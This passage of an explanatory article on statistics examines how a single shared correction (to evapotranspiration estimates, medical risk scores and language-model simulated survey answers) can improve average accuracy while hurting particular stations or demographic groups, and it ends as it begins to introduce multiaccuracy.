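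The average benefit over records and the average over stations can have opposite signs. Suppose one station has 900 records with an average benefit of 0.1 mm, and another has 100 records with an average benefit of −0.3 mm. Pooling the records gives a benefit of 0.06 mm, while averaging the stations gives −0.1 mm. The identity holds for both averages, as long as the errors and the benefits have the same weights.

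Averaging by station prevents long records from outweighing short ones, but it can still hide a failure. If estimates improve by 0.1 mm at each of 150 stations and worsen by 10 mm at one other, the station average still improves by 0.03 mm. The failure is visible only in the results for individual stations or in the largest losses.

### Thirty-two records from a cotton field

The worst failure in the preprint occurred in an exploratory run with three networks instead of ten, at the manilacotton station, which the networks had not trained on. The site is a research cotton field, according to PhenoCam, a network of vegetation cameras. It had 32 records with physically impossible weather values. Gain accepted the correction on all 32 and predicted an average benefit of 0.83 mm a day, about three quarters of OpenET's error there. Instead, the correction raised the error from 1.095 to 22.681 mm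 a day.

*Eddy covariance measurements of carbon dioxide and water fluxes* (Fong, Reba and colleagues, 2020) reports average evapotranspiration of 3.5 mm a day and a peak of 7.6 mm on a cotton field in the same part of the country, possibly the same field. The average error after correction was three times that peak, so even a crude limit on plausible values would have caught many of these estimates.

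The size of the corrections was another warning sign. They averaged 21.98 mm, whereas 95% of the corrections used to set the selectors' limits were below 1.17 mm. The disagreement between the networks, measured by the standard deviation of their outputs, was also unusually large at 39.42 mm, more than a hundred times its 95th percentile of 0.37 mm.

Gain had both numbers among its inputs and still predicted a benefit, probably because decision trees divide each input at thresholds learned from the training data. A disagreement of 39 mm falls into the same branch as any other value above the highest threshold, so the predicted benefit stays within the range seen in training. The networks' outputs have no such limit and tend to keep changing linearly beyond the training data, so they can produce absurd corrections when an input is absurd. SupportGain rejected all 32 corrections because the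 inputs were too far from the training data.

A correction also can't increase the error by more than its own size. By the triangle inequality, |y − o − g| ≤ |y − o| + |g|, so the realized benefit is never below −|g|. At the cotton field, the average harm of 21.586 mm was 98% of this maximum. Capping every correction at 1.17 mm would have limited the average harm to at most 1.17 mm, even if the faulty weather data had gone undetected.

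In a data set of 16,400 records from 151 stations, an increase of this size on 32 records would add only 0.04 mm to the pooled error. If those were all of one station's records, the increase would add 0.14 mm to the average of the 151 station errors, which is easier to notice when typical errors are around 0.8 mm.

This was a single station, however, and on average the corrections did much less harm to other records with impossible weather values. On 133 such records from 21 other stations, the error was 0.755 mm a day for OpenET alone, 0.776 with SupportGain and 0.791 with Gain. Trotta cautions that an impossible value doesn't prove that a sensor was faulty. Volk and colleagues describe the weather variables they estimated for the tower archive as ancillary, intended mainly to help check the evapotranspiration data.

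Trotta tested how selectors respond to known faults by altering the weather inputs to mimic unit errors, using ten networks for each station that had not trained on it. When wind speed was multiplied by 3.6, as if it had been supplied in kilometres per hour instead of metres per second, SupportGain's error was 0.148 mm a day lower than Gain's, mostly because it kept the uncorrected OpenET estimate more often. SupportGain accepted 9.3% of the corrections, while Gain accepted 51.8%. When Fahrenheit temperatures were read as Celsius, SupportGain's error was 0.49 mm a day lower than Gain's, and it accepted fewer than 0.3% of the corrections.

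With unaltered weather, the difference was only 0.006 mm in SupportGain's favour, with a 95% interval from −0.007 to 0.019. Checking the distance from the training data therefore reduced accuracy little or not at all in these tests, but we cannot tell from them how often the check would be needed, because Trotta chose the faults. Training Gain on artificially altered weather also helped. It reduced the error from 1.242 to 0.862 mm in an exploratory test with wind speeds multiplied by ten, almost the same as SupportGain's 0.853 mm.

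### A correction trained on all land, applied to cropland

Trotta also compared the correction trained on all stations with one trained only on cropland, testing both on the same 3,234 cropland records from 49 stations.

| Estimate | Mean absolute error (mm a day) | Average benefit over OpenET |
|---|---|---|
| OpenET alone | 0.837 | 0 |
| All-station correction, applied to every record | 0.885 | −0.048 |
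| All-station correction with SupportGain | 0.829 | 0.008 |
| Cropland correction, applied to every record | 0.777 | 0.060 |
| Cropland correction with SupportGain | 0.788 | 0.049 |

Applied to every record, the all-station correction raised the error on cropland by about 6%, while the cropland correction lowered it by about 7%. The cropland networks had far fewer training records, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain why the all-station networks did worse.

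A more likely explanation is that OpenET's errors differ by land type. Its monthly estimates average about 6% too low at cropland sites and 27% too high at evergreen forest sites. Where the two have similar inputs, a network that isn't given the land type will learn a correction somewhere between what each needs, much as the driving app's correction falls between what the bridge and other roads need. Testing this explanation would require adding land type to the all-station networks' inputs, which Trotta did not do.

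With the all-station correction, SupportGain accepted 64.1% of the corrections for cropland. Their benefit, averaged over all records, was 0.008 mm, or about 0.01 mm per accepted correction. Applying every correction gives an average of −0.048 mm, so by the identity the rejected 35.9% must account for −0.056 mm, or about −0.16 mm each. SupportGain therefore filtered out corrections that would have done considerable harm. With the cropland correction, the same calculation gives an average benefit of about +0.03 mm for the rejected corrections, so SupportGain discarded some that would have helped.

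These results do not show that an average gain concealed the harm to cropland, because the preprint gives neither the overall error of the all-station correction applied to every record nor OpenET's error on the same records. The only overall error it gives for the main test is 0.801 mm a day with SupportGain, which can't replace either figure. Cropland makes up 49 of the 101 test stations. For the station average to improve while cropland error rose by 0.048 mm, error at the other 52 stations would have had to fall by more than 0.045 mm on average, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

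The harm to cropland is uncertain because Trotta gives no interval for the difference between 0.885 and 0.837. There is stronger evidence that training on cropland works better. When each correction was applied to every record, the difference was 0.108 mm (95% interval 0.039 to 0.206), although Trotta chose this comparison after seeing the results. A planned comparison, which used SupportGain to decide when to apply each correction, gave a difference of 0.041 mm (interval 0.009 to 0.079). The cropland correction did better in eight of the nine test years, but those years share many stations. Trotta had also picked SupportGain because it had the lowest error on data that included these cropland records. The intervals don't account for that choice or for how retraining the networks might change the results.

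The study has a single author, and many of its analyses are exploratory, including the one with the cotton field. None of the 40 comparisons planned for the all-station test was significant after adjustment for multiple comparisons. All 360 network fits in the cropland run reached the limit of 120 training rounds and produced non-convergence warnings, so longer training could change the errors of both the corrections and the selectors.

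## Medical risk scores recalibrated for a new population

Doctors often estimate a patient's risk with a score developed in another country or decade. When the predicted risks don't match what happens locally, the usual remedy is *recalibration*, which refits one or two numbers and leaves the rest of the score unchanged. Like Trotta's all-station correction, it usually applies the same adjustment to everyone. In a UK study of kidney failure, recalibration improved the predictions for low-risk patients but made some predictions for high-risk patients too low.

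### What recalibration adjusts

Debray, Collins and colleagues (2023) explain in *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* that patients' baseline risk and the strength of each predictor's effect on the outcome differ between hospitals and regions. Recalibration can fix a wrong baseline and strengthen or weaken all the predictors together, but it can't change the effect of one predictor alone.

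Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe how to measure the mismatch. *Calibration-in-the-large* compares the average predicted risk with the event rate. If a score predicts 10% on average and 6% of patients have the event, it over-predicts. The *calibration slope* measures the spread of the predictions. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high predictions too high and low ones too low, while a slope above 1 means they are too close together.

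Both measures come from a regression on log-odds, where the log-odds of a risk p are log(p/(1 − p)):

log-odds of the event = α + β × log-odds of the predicted risk.

The slope is β and the intercept is α. With β held at 1, α measures calibration-in-the-large, and a negative value means that predicted risks are too high on average. *Logistic recalibration* fits both numbers and computes new predictions from the formula, while *recalibration-in-the-large* fits only α. If α is 0 and β is 0.5, a predicted risk of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (3 to 1), and a risk of 10% becomes 25%. As long as β is positive, the order of patients by predicted risk stays the same.

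A recalibrated score always has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 on the data used to recalibrate it, so these values, like the driving app's flat residual plots, give no information about any group. Van Calster and colleagues add that even for the whole population, a good intercept and slope don't guarantee that predicted and observed risks agree at every level of risk.

Local event rates alone don't show which way to adjust a score. Van Calster and colleagues cite a model of coronary artery disease developed at centres where 31% of patients had the disease. In Innsbruck, 44% had it, so one might have expected the model to under-predict risk there. Instead it over-predicted, with a calibration intercept of −1.04.

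### One new baseline for kidney failure

The Kidney Failure Risk Equation estimates the chance that someone with chronic kidney disease will need dialysis or a transplant within two or five years. Its inputs are age, sex, the estimated rate at which the kidneys filter blood, and the amount of the protein albumin in the urine. In *The Kidney Failure Risk Equation for prediction of end stage renal disease*, Major, Shepherd and colleagues (2019) tested the equation on 35,539 patients from 93 general practices in the English East Midlands, 429 of whom reached kidney failure within five years. It ranked patients very well but overestimated risks below 20%.

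The equation has the form

risk = 1 − S^k,

where S is the baseline survival, the probability that a patient with average values of the predictors avoids kidney failure for the whole period. The number k is a patient's hazard, or rate of kidney failure, relative to that average patient. Major and colleagues raised the five-year S from 0.9365 to 0.9570 and left k alone. This has the same effect as cutting everyone's hazard by a third, since log(0.9570)/log(0.9365) = 0.67.

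But the calibration slope was 1.08 (95% interval 1.03 to 1.13), so true hazards were more spread out than the equation predicted. The last column below shows what a slope of 1.08 would imply if the new baseline were exactly right for the patient with k = 1.

| Relative hazard k | Risk with old baseline | Risk with new baseline | Risk if the slope is 1.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.65% | 0.44% | 0.37% |
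| 1 | 6.4% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| 5 | 28% | 20% | 22% |
| 20 | 73% | 58% | 67% |

In this illustration, the new baseline brings the predictions for the first three patients closer to their true risk, but for the patient with k = 20 it turns an over-prediction of about 6 points into an under-prediction of about 9. The two-year results fit this explanation. The two-year model's slope, 1.14, was further from 1 than the five-year model's, and Major and colleagues found that it under-predicted more at high risk.

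The under-prediction would do harm only in decisions with a high risk threshold, such as 60%. Major and colleagues examined rules for referring patients to a kidney specialist, one of which requires a five-year risk of at least 5%. The new baseline raises the k needed for referral under that rule from 0.78 to 1.17, so a patient with k = 20 would be referred with either baseline. With a 3% threshold, the original equation would have made 84% more patients eligible for referral than the existing guideline criteria did. The recalibrated equation would have made 23% more eligible, and it identified as many of the patients who later reached kidney failure as the guideline did.

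### White and South Asian patients with the same baseline

Maher, Teece and colleagues (2023), in *Using the kidney failure risk equation to predict end-stage kidney disease*, used the same data to compare 27,017 White patients with 2,728 South Asian patients. With the original equation, the ratio of observed to expected kidney failures was 0.62 (95% interval 0.51 to 0.74) for White patients and 0.98 (0.79 to 1.17) for South Asian patients. The over-prediction that prompted the recalibration therefore occurred mostly in White patients.

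Cutting every hazard by a third is close to the correction that the predictions for White patients needed. For South Asian patients, it would raise the ratio of observed to predicted kidney failures from 0.98 to about 1.45 if all their risks were small, and to about 1.2 if all were as high as for k = 20. The group would then have 20–45% more kidney failures than predicted, although its average prediction had been about right before the cut. These ratios are calculated from the published figures, because Maher and colleagues didn't test the 0.9570 baseline on each group. NICE, the body that writes England's clinical guidelines, recommends the equation with the UK recalibration.

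The right adjustment may go in the opposite direction for other patients. *Investigation of end-stage kidney disease risk prediction in an ethnically diverse cohort* found that the equation under-predicted risk for both White and African Caribbean people with type 2 diabetes. Lowering the baseline for these patients would have increased the average error.

Stewart, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Use of the kidney failure risk equation*, also point out that the equation ignores the possibility that a patient dies before their kidneys fail. Changing the baseline doesn't fix this. In the East Midlands data, deaths were 16 times as common as kidney failures. Someone who dies first will never need dialysis, so ignoring deaths overstates the risk. The overstatement is probably greater for White patients, because 20% of them died within five years, compared with 8% of South Asian patients.

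### A malnutrition score in New York

Liou, Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*, studied a score that five hospitals in New York's Mount Sinai system use to decide which patients a dietitian should see first. They recalibrated the score using data from 49,652 patients from 2021 and 2022, then tested the recalibrated score on 17,278 patients from 2023. In the table, the average gap is the mean distance between predicted and observed risk, in percentage points.

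| | Intercept, before → after | Slope, before → after | Average gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | −1.17 → −0.07 | 1.37 → 0.88 | 19 → 1 |
| Black | −1.07 → 0 | 1.43 → 0.91 | 17 → 1 |
| White | −1.17 → −0.15 | 1.29 → 0.82 | 20 → 2 |
| Men | −0.88 → 0 | 1.40 → 0.88 | 15 → 2 |
| Women | −1.49 → −0.11 | 1.42 → 0.91 | 24 → 1 |

Logistic recalibration also improved calibration for each type of insurance and each type of hospital. Refitting the intercept alone reduced the average gap for all patients to 4 points, but at the worst point of the curve, predictions were still off by 22 points, compared with 3 after logistic recalibration.

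The score had over-predicted by similar amounts for Black and White patients, so one correction could serve both. The result for men and women is harder to explain. Before recalibration, a score of 50% corresponded to a true risk of about 29% for men and 18% for women, according to the fitted intercepts. A formula that uses only the score has to give a man and a woman with the same score the same new value. Adding one constant to everyone's log-odds should have raised the two intercepts almost equally, because the slopes were nearly the same, but in the intercept-only version they rose by 1.27 for men and 1.89 for women. Liou and colleagues describe fitting the recalibration to all patients, but judging by these numbers, they seem to have corrected men and women separately. If so, the improvement for women isn't evidence that a shared correction would have worked.

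Along with better calibration, the share of malnourished patients whom the score flagged fell from 75% to 35%, and to 27% among women. The 2023 data included about 4,000 malnourished patients, so the score missed roughly 1,600 more of them. The hospitals' cutoffs, between 44% and 58%, had suited the old, inflated scores. The line fitted to all patients converts an old score of 50% to a risk of about 24%, well below any of these cutoffs. A shared recalibration keeps patients in the same order of risk, so converting each cutoff with the same formula would flag the same patients as before.

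The study includes only patients whom a dietitian had evaluated. Because the score influences who gets evaluated, patients with low scores are probably under-represented, and the calibration for them is less certain.

### Diabetes scores recalibrated in each cohort

*Evaluation of Diabetes Risk Models Applied to the Prediction of Incident Dysglycaemia* (Fortuin‐de Smidt, Wennberg and colleagues, 2026) tested five scores on 1,607 Ghanaians (some of them migrants), 515 Black South Africans from Soweto, and 3,044 people from northern Sweden. It fitted a separate intercept and slope for each population. The outcome was dysglycaemia, which includes prediabetes as well as diabetes. The scores had been built to predict or detect diabetes alone, so some under-prediction was inevitable. The table shows two of the scores, the Finnish FINDRISK and the French DESIR.

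| | Ghanaian | Soweto | Swedish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developed dysglycaemia | 17.7% | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| FINDRISK: predicted ÷ observed risk, before | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| FINDRISK: average gap after, in points | 1.2 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| DESIR: predicted ÷ observed risk, before | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| DESIR: average gap after, in points | 2.2 | 1.2 | 2.3 |

After recalibration, the ratio of predicted to observed risk and the calibration slope were close to 1 for every score in every cohort. This was bound to happen because Fortuin‐de Smidt and colleagues fitted and tested the correction on the same people. The average gap between predicted and observed risk is better evidence, because fitting the correction's two numbers doesn't force that gap to zero. It was at most 3.4 points for any score, but it might be larger in new patients.

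The remaining errors varied by sex and cohort. Most scores were more accurate for women than for men in the Ghanaian and Swedish cohorts, but the Soweto cohort showed no consistent pattern. Of the five scores, FINDRISK had the smallest gap between women and men in two cohorts and the largest in Soweto, perhaps because it divides waist measurements at fixed cutoffs. Other research suggests that the common 80 cm threshold for women is too low for Black South African women, and that 91.8 cm would be better. However, the Soweto cohort had only 515 participants, so some of its gap may be noise.

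The clinical Framingham score, which also uses blood tests, still underestimated diabetes risk in Ghanaian and South African men with low predicted risks. Fortuin‐de Smidt and colleagues suspect that it misses men who develop diabetes while lean, without the usual warning signs. If such a man has the same score as someone at low risk, adjusting the intercept and slope will still give them both the same predicted risk.

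For the same reason, recalibration didn't make the scores better at distinguishing people who would develop dysglycaemia from those who wouldn't. The scores always had less than a 70% chance of ranking a person who developed it above one who didn't. In Soweto, using a recalibrated score was better than offering prevention to everyone only if the minimum risk thought to justify prevention was about 30% or higher.

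### Base rates in intensive care

Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, show how a wrong average limits accuracy within a group. They define a group's *mean discrepancy* as the difference between the share of patients for whom the model predicts the event and the share who actually have it. By the triangle inequality,

accuracy ≤ 1 − mean discrepancy.

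If a model predicts death for 30% of a group and 10% die, at least 20% of its predictions for that group are wrong. A model trained mostly on patients with a different death rate can easily make this error, even if its predictions are right on average across all patients.

Tan and colleagues trained models on 1,000 patients from each of 12 American hospitals, then added 1,000 patients from the same or another hospital. They tested the models with and without calibration by isotonic regression, which fits a flexible rising curve to the score instead of fitting only two numbers. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the least helpful and the median choice of added data.

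| | Worst, uncalibrated | Worst, calibrated | Median, uncalibrated | Median, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White patients | −3.4 | +1.2 | +0.7 | +2.2 |
| Black patients | −4.1 | −5.9 | +0.6 | +1.5 |
| Patients listed as "Other" | −3.4 | −13.0 | +1.2 | +0.1 |

The paper's text reports that calibration with added data improved the worst cases on average, but the table shows this improvement only for White patients. Each calibration curve came from 200 patients. At 11 of the 12 hospitals, the "Other" group made up 2–8% of patients, so it would typically supply 4 to 16 of the 200, and the curve mostly reflects patients outside that group. Small numbers also make the measurements unreliable. With 400 test patients per hospital, a single patient can change the "Other" group's accuracy by several points, and the drop for Black patients is well within the reported uncertainty.

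### When one or two numbers are enough

A shared recalibration can work for every group if patients with the same score have the same true risk regardless of group, and if the log-odds of that risk follow a straight line in the log-odds of the score. Researchers can check this before recalibrating by fitting α and β within each group. In New York, the intercepts for Black and White patients differed by 0.10 and the slopes by 0.14, both small next to the overall intercept of −1.17. In the kidney data, the intercept was −0.39 for White patients and +0.11 for South Asian patients, so any shift that improves the average prediction for one group moves it in the wrong direction for the other.

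If only the baseline differs, each group needs its own intercept. Maher and colleagues tried this, and the ratio of observed to expected kidney failures became 0.94 for White patients and 1.00 for South Asian patients. But the slope for South Asian patients stayed at 0.84, because changing a baseline doesn't affect the spread. Rescaling k as well moved the slope to 0.92. Estimating each extra parameter requires enough events, and South Asian patients had only 104 kidney failures in five years.

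Maher and colleagues then refitted the whole equation, letting the effects of albumin and filtration rate differ by ethnicity. They compared the versions under a rule that refers patients whose five-year risk is at least 5% or whose albumin is very high. The rule missed 30 kidney failures with either version, but it produced 698 unnecessary referrals with separate baselines and 506 with the refitted equation. They developed and tested the new equation on the same patients, so it may do less well on others.

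Refitting a risk score for two ethnic groups leaves its calibration unchecked in other groups, such as older South Asian women. Multicalibration requires the score to be calibrated within each of a large collection of overlapping groups.

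## Simulated survey answers shifted to match human data

Researchers and companies have begun using language models to answer surveys in place of people. The simulated answers are often far off, so some researchers collect a small number of human answers and shift the simulated average to match. Like the new baseline for kidney failure, the shift is the same for everyone. It gives an unbiased estimate of the population average however inaccurate the model is, but not of the average for women or for older people. In a test on US health-survey data, applying one shift to every group made the estimates more accurate for six of seven groups but less accurate for women, who made up half the sample.

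### How a language model stands in for a respondent

The simplest method is to give the model details about a person, such as age, sex and income, and ask it to answer as that person would. Researchers can also add a summary of the person's earlier answers, or *fine-tune* the model (train it further) on past survey responses. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) compared four such methods on one question about diet and two about public opinion. Before correction, the average error was between 35% and 86% of the true value, depending on the method.

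A short description of a person leaves out most of what makes people differ. Among women in their late sixties with the same ethnicity, similar weights and no special diet, daily energy intake ranged from 500 to 2,500 kilocalories. Telling the model someone's sex or age also doesn't ensure that its answers differ between groups the way real answers do, a distinction that *Necessary for What?* (2026) draws.

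### The prediction-powered estimator

Suppose a researcher has demographic records for a large population and human answers from 100 people drawn at random from it. Write ŷ for a simulated answer and y for a human one. *Prediction-powered inference* estimates the population mean as

average of ŷ over all records + average of (y − ŷ) over the 100 people.

The second term is the average residual, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) call the *rectifier* in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. If the simulated answers average 1,900 kilocalories and the ones for the 100 people are 150 too high on average, the estimate is 1,750.

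The proof that this is unbiased takes one line:

E[ŷ] + E[y − ŷ] = E[y].

The simulated answers cancel, so adding 500 to every one of them would raise the first term by 500, lower the second by 500, and leave the estimate unchanged. A better model makes the estimate less noisy but doesn't change its bias. With many records, the variance is about Var(y − ŷ)/100, compared with Var(y)/100 for the human answers alone.

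The proof holds only if the respondents come from the same population as the records, a condition that Tigre and Souto (2026) stress in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*. If 80 of the 100 respondents were women and the model's errors differed by sex, even the population average would be biased. The researcher must also keep the respondents' answers out of the model's training data.

A refinement called PPI++ multiplies ŷ by a number λ in both terms and picks the λ that gives the most precise estimate. When λ is 0, the estimate is the average human answer. In the diet data, λ averaged about 0.15, so the estimates depended mostly on the human answers. With fine-tuned models, the simulation added about as much precision as three extra respondents. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies the same estimator for language models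 that grade other models' answers.

### Two groups whose errors cancel

Suppose 60% of people under 50 and 40% of older people support a policy, and the two groups are equally large. The model puts support at 50% in both. Its overall average is right, so the expected shift is zero and the corrected estimate stays at 50%, even though the estimate for each group is off by 10 points. Collecting more human answers won't reveal these errors if the researcher looks only at the average residual, because +10 and −10 cancel.

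More generally, let the first group have share p and average residual b₁, and let the rest have average residual b₂. The expected shift is p × b₁ + (1 − p) × b₂. If the researcher adds it to everyone's answers, the first group is left with an average residual of

b₁ − p × b₁ − (1 − p) × b₂ = (1 − p) × (b₁ − b₂).

For the driving app's bridge, this gives 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 minutes, as before. The remaining error depends only on how much the groups' errors differ, because adding the same number to both doesn't change that difference. In the policy example, the true gap between younger and older people is 20 points, and the simulated gap is zero before and after any shift.

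If the two groups are equally large, they end up with errors of the same size in opposite directions. A group's error then grows if the other group's error was more than three times as large in the same direction, or larger by any amount in the opposite direction.

The estimator is therefore sound for one national figure, but the proof doesn't cover adding the national shift to a table of results by age or sex.

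### One shift for every group in a US health survey

Krsteski and colleagues tried that step on 2015–2016 data from NHANES, a US government health survey. The data contained more than 16,000 accounts of a day's eating from about 8,500 people, with an average intake of 1,766 kilocalories. The researchers tested GPT-4o mini and three small open models, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The models listed foods and amounts, which software converted into kilocalories using a government nutrient database.

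To compare groups, Krsteski and colleagues used models fine-tuned on the survey's first round. They computed a PPI++ estimate of the population mean from 100 human answers, then shifted every simulated answer by the same amount so that the average matched the estimate. In their main results, the estimate reduced the fine-tuned models' bias for the whole population from 7.03% to 3.33% of the true mean. The table gives each group's bias as a percentage, ignoring its direction.

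| Group | People | Bias before | Bias after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 3,608 | 4.62% | 7.32% | +58% |
| Men | 3,419 | 13.86% | 8.72% | −37% |
| Non-Hispanic White | 2,342 | 7.93% | 4.38% | −45% |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 1,525 | 5.79% | 3.45% | −40% |
| Mexican American | 1,312 | 7.77% | 4.83% | −38% |
| Income $35,000–44,999 | 717 | 8.34% | 4.25% | −49% |
| Income $100,000 and over | 1,182 | 8.34% | 5.54% | −34% |

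Tigre and Souto cite a 58.5% increase in error for women without giving the absolute figures. That increase was 2.7 points on a small base, while the 37% decrease for men was 5.1 points. After the shift, the estimate for women was still closer to the truth than the estimate for men.

Saying that six of seven groups improved makes the result sound better than it was, because the group that got worse, women, contains 51% of the people. The race and income groups also contain both sexes, probably in similar proportions, so their averages tend to improve whenever the overall average does. The estimates for the women within them may still have become worse. The list of groups is also incomplete, since the three racial and ethnic groups cover about three quarters of the sample and the two income bands just over a quarter.

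Krsteski and colleagues conclude that the correction seems to reduce disparities between groups, though they call for more validation. The difference in bias between men and women shrank from 9.2 points to 1.4. But with two groups of nearly equal size, an accurate shift leaves errors of about equal size whatever the model has learned about either sex. On these figures, the shift also likely made the estimates for women less accurate, because the bias for men had been three times as large in percentage terms and, since men eat more on average, more than three times as large in kilocalories.

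The paper also states that 100 responses can bring group estimates to within 5% of the truth. But in its table, the corrected estimates for three of the seven groups, including men and women, are off by more than 5%.

It is unclear how much of the increase for women would recur with another sample. The table has no intervals, and the fine-tuned models' estimates of individual intake were off by 815 kilocalories on average, so a correction based on 100 people could easily be off by several percent. The figures are probably averages over several models or samples, because a single shift could produce the changes for both sexes only if women ate nearly twice as much as men, or less than half as much.

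### A right average with every group wrong

Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026), in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, argue that a synthetic sample can match a population mean and still be wrong for every group, so long as the errors offset. They give three mechanisms that cause errors in groups:

- A model can learn national figures directly, for example from published polls, without learning how groups differ.
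- Models are less accurate for people who are rare in their training data, such as older people, people on low incomes and speakers of less common languages.
- Developers train models to be helpful and capable, and such models are bad at imitating someone who doesn't know an option exists or can't manage an application. They will therefore overestimate how many people take up an offer, most of all in groups where these obstacles are common.

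Only the first mechanism explains why errors would cancel. If a model knows the national figure but not how groups differ, its estimates must be too high for some groups and too low for others. The third mechanism pushes the estimates for every group in the same direction, so it would also distort the average, and comparing that average with a human sample would reveal part of the problem.

In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) found that errors for different groups partly cancelled out. The simulated answers were off by 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, but only 6.6 overall. The model had pulled every group toward an even split, as in the policy example.

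*Beyond the Mean* (2026) measured the distance between the answer distributions of humans and a simulator tuned on human data. The distance was 0.17 across all 1,392 respondents, but 0.22 for independents, 0.27 for conservatives and 0.31 for liberals. Small samples tend to inflate such distances, but sample size can't fully explain these differences, because age groups not much larger than the liberal group had distances of only 0.16 to 0.20.

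Both sides of this debate have commercial interests. Morris and colleagues published their study with Verasight, a survey firm that competes with simulated respondents. Four of the seven people who wrote the Kutzner paper are founders or employees of Artificial Societies, which sells simulated audiences and paid for the other three's time. The paper is an argument and contains no new data.

Kutzner and colleagues want researchers to name the groups before they see any results, and to choose them for the decision at hand. For an electricity tariff that rewards charging cars at certain hours, whether a household has its own charging point probably matters more than its demographics. Researchers would then report:

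- the error in each group and in the worst group, alongside the average
- the number of human respondents in each group, with intervals
- the human data behind any correction, group by group
- the spread of simulated answers within each group compared with the human spread

They would also report combinations of the two or three most relevant attributes where the data allow, and keep groups without human data in the table, labeled as such. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) already reports the largest and the average absolute group error, because positive and negative errors can cancel out.

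A validity guarantee applies to corrected subgroup estimates only if the researcher estimates the correction within the subgroup. After citing the population results of Krsteski and colleagues, Kutzner and colleagues write that the guarantee applies to these estimates, but that sentence omits this condition.

### Correcting each group separately

The one-line proof also holds within a group. Adding the average residual of the women who answered to the simulated average for all women gives an unbiased estimate for women. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) sets up group means this way, treating each group as a separate target. The survey records everyone's sex and age, so the information required for this correction is available, unlike in the case of the air sensors, which cannot identify dust.

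If the errors vary equally within every group, estimating each group's result as precisely as 100 human answers estimate the population's takes 100 human answers per group. That means 200 answers for men and women, and 1,400 for 14 combinations of sex and age band. If the researcher samples at random instead of recruiting for each group, the total needed depends on the smallest group's share of the population. In a Korean survey with these 14 groups, the smallest contains less than 3% of respondents, so a random sample would need about 3,500 people to include 100 from that group.

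When a group has few answers, a separate correction can be less accurate than the shared one, because it removes bias but adds noise. Suppose individual residuals have a standard deviation of 45 points, and a shared shift based on 100 people leaves a group with a bias of 10 points. A separate correction then has lower squared error once it uses answers from about 17 people in the group. If the remaining bias is only 3 points, the threshold is about 70 people.

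Distributing the human answers well saves some money, but little compared with the total cost, which grows with every group. Ye and colleagues use a rule that gives each target answers in proportion to the square root of its importance times its residual variance, divided by the cost per answer. Across 68 survey questions, the residual variance differed by a factor of ten, so the question with the highest variance should get about three times as many answers as the one with the lowest. Their method, which learns the variances as answers come in, matched the accuracy of an equal split with up to 4.5% fewer answers on that survey and up to 22.7% fewer in simulations.

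*Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates* (Kim, 2026) compared ten methods on the Korean survey, which asks about media use. The best method that used only the sampled human answers was a multilevel model, which estimates each group partly from its own respondents and partly from the others. With 100 respondents, it was as accurate as separate group averages with about 400. None of the planned methods that used simulated answers reliably beat it. But the multilevel model's intervals contained the true values less often than they should have, and this got worse as the sample grew.

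Kim also tested a correction for the simulated answers that varies with age, fitted across all the groups with human data. The correction also worked for groups without human data, and because the simulated answers were so biased, the gain outweighed the added noise at every sample size. In an exploratory analysis, Kim gave the multilevel model the simulated rates as an extra input. This improved its estimates for groups with no human respondents at every sample size when the rates came from one language model, but only at the smallest sample size when they came from the other.

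Even a shared shift can work if the groups have most of their error in common. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) estimated one shift per answer option from a few groups with known answers and applied it to other groups. This reduced the average error in a test with four models, and it took between two and ten known groups to work reliably. But in a related test where the models had to commit to definite answers, the simulated answers varied between groups for at most 5 of 13 options, and a shared shift can't add the missing differences.

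A safer way to share information across groups is to improve the predictions jointly but correct them separately. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) learns one recalibration from all tasks, then estimates a final correction for each task from that task's own human labels. If each group is a task, a recalibration that suits most groups but fits one poorly makes that group's estimate noisier without biasing it. Separate corrections can also make the national estimate more precise. In a test on real data, *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) divided the records into ten strata and got narrower intervals for an overall mean than PPI++ did.

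All of these methods depend on how researchers define the groups. Kim's study has no personas under 19, so its simulated "teens" are all 19, while those in the survey are 10 to 19. A researcher who corrected the NHANES data separately for men and women could still miss an error among low-income women.

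## Corrections that search for the groups they fail

Correcting simulated survey answers one group at a time helps only the groups that a researcher thought to list. Since the late 2010s, computer scientists have developed corrections that search for the groups instead. These methods train an *auditor*, a model or procedure that looks for systematic errors in a predictor's residuals, and adjust the predictions wherever it finds some. Researchers don't have to name the groups in advance, but the auditor can find only groups that can be described using its inputs. Even for those groups, the correction may make predictions less accurate. In one early experiment, it halved the error for women and more than quadrupled it for men.

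### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposed two standards for predictors that output probabilities. Each applies to a stated collection of groups, C. The groups can overlap and be very numerous. For example, C could contain every group defined by some combination of four yes-or-no attributes.

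*Multiaccuracy* means near-zero bias on every group in C at once. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, write it as

E[c(x) × (f(x) − y)] ≤ α for every c in C,

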